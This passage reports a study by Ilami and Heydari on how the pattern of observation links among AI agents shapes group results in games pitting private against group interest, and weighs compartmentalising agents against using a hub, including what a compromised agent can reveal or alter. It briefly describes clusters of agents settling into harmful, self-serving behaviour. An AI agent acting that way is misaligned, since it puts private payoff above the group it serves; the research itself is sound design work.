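Who observed whom mattered mainly in the games where private and group interests conflicted. With 40 observation links, the worst arrangement was two clusters joined by a bridge, where the group did 13% to 33% worse than in the best arrangement. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settled into harmful behaviour and had too little contact with the other to correct it. The network with hubs tended to do best, although its advantage was less clear. Dividing agents into compartments is therefore not necessarily safer than giving them a hub.

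These agents saw one another's actions and had no separate facts to combine. If a task needs all eight pieces, hiding one from the deciding agent guarantees the failure that the other remedies are meant to prevent. Limiting access can reduce what a compromised agent can reveal or alter, but it also makes checking harder, because an agent that cannot see the source of a claim has to trust the hub.
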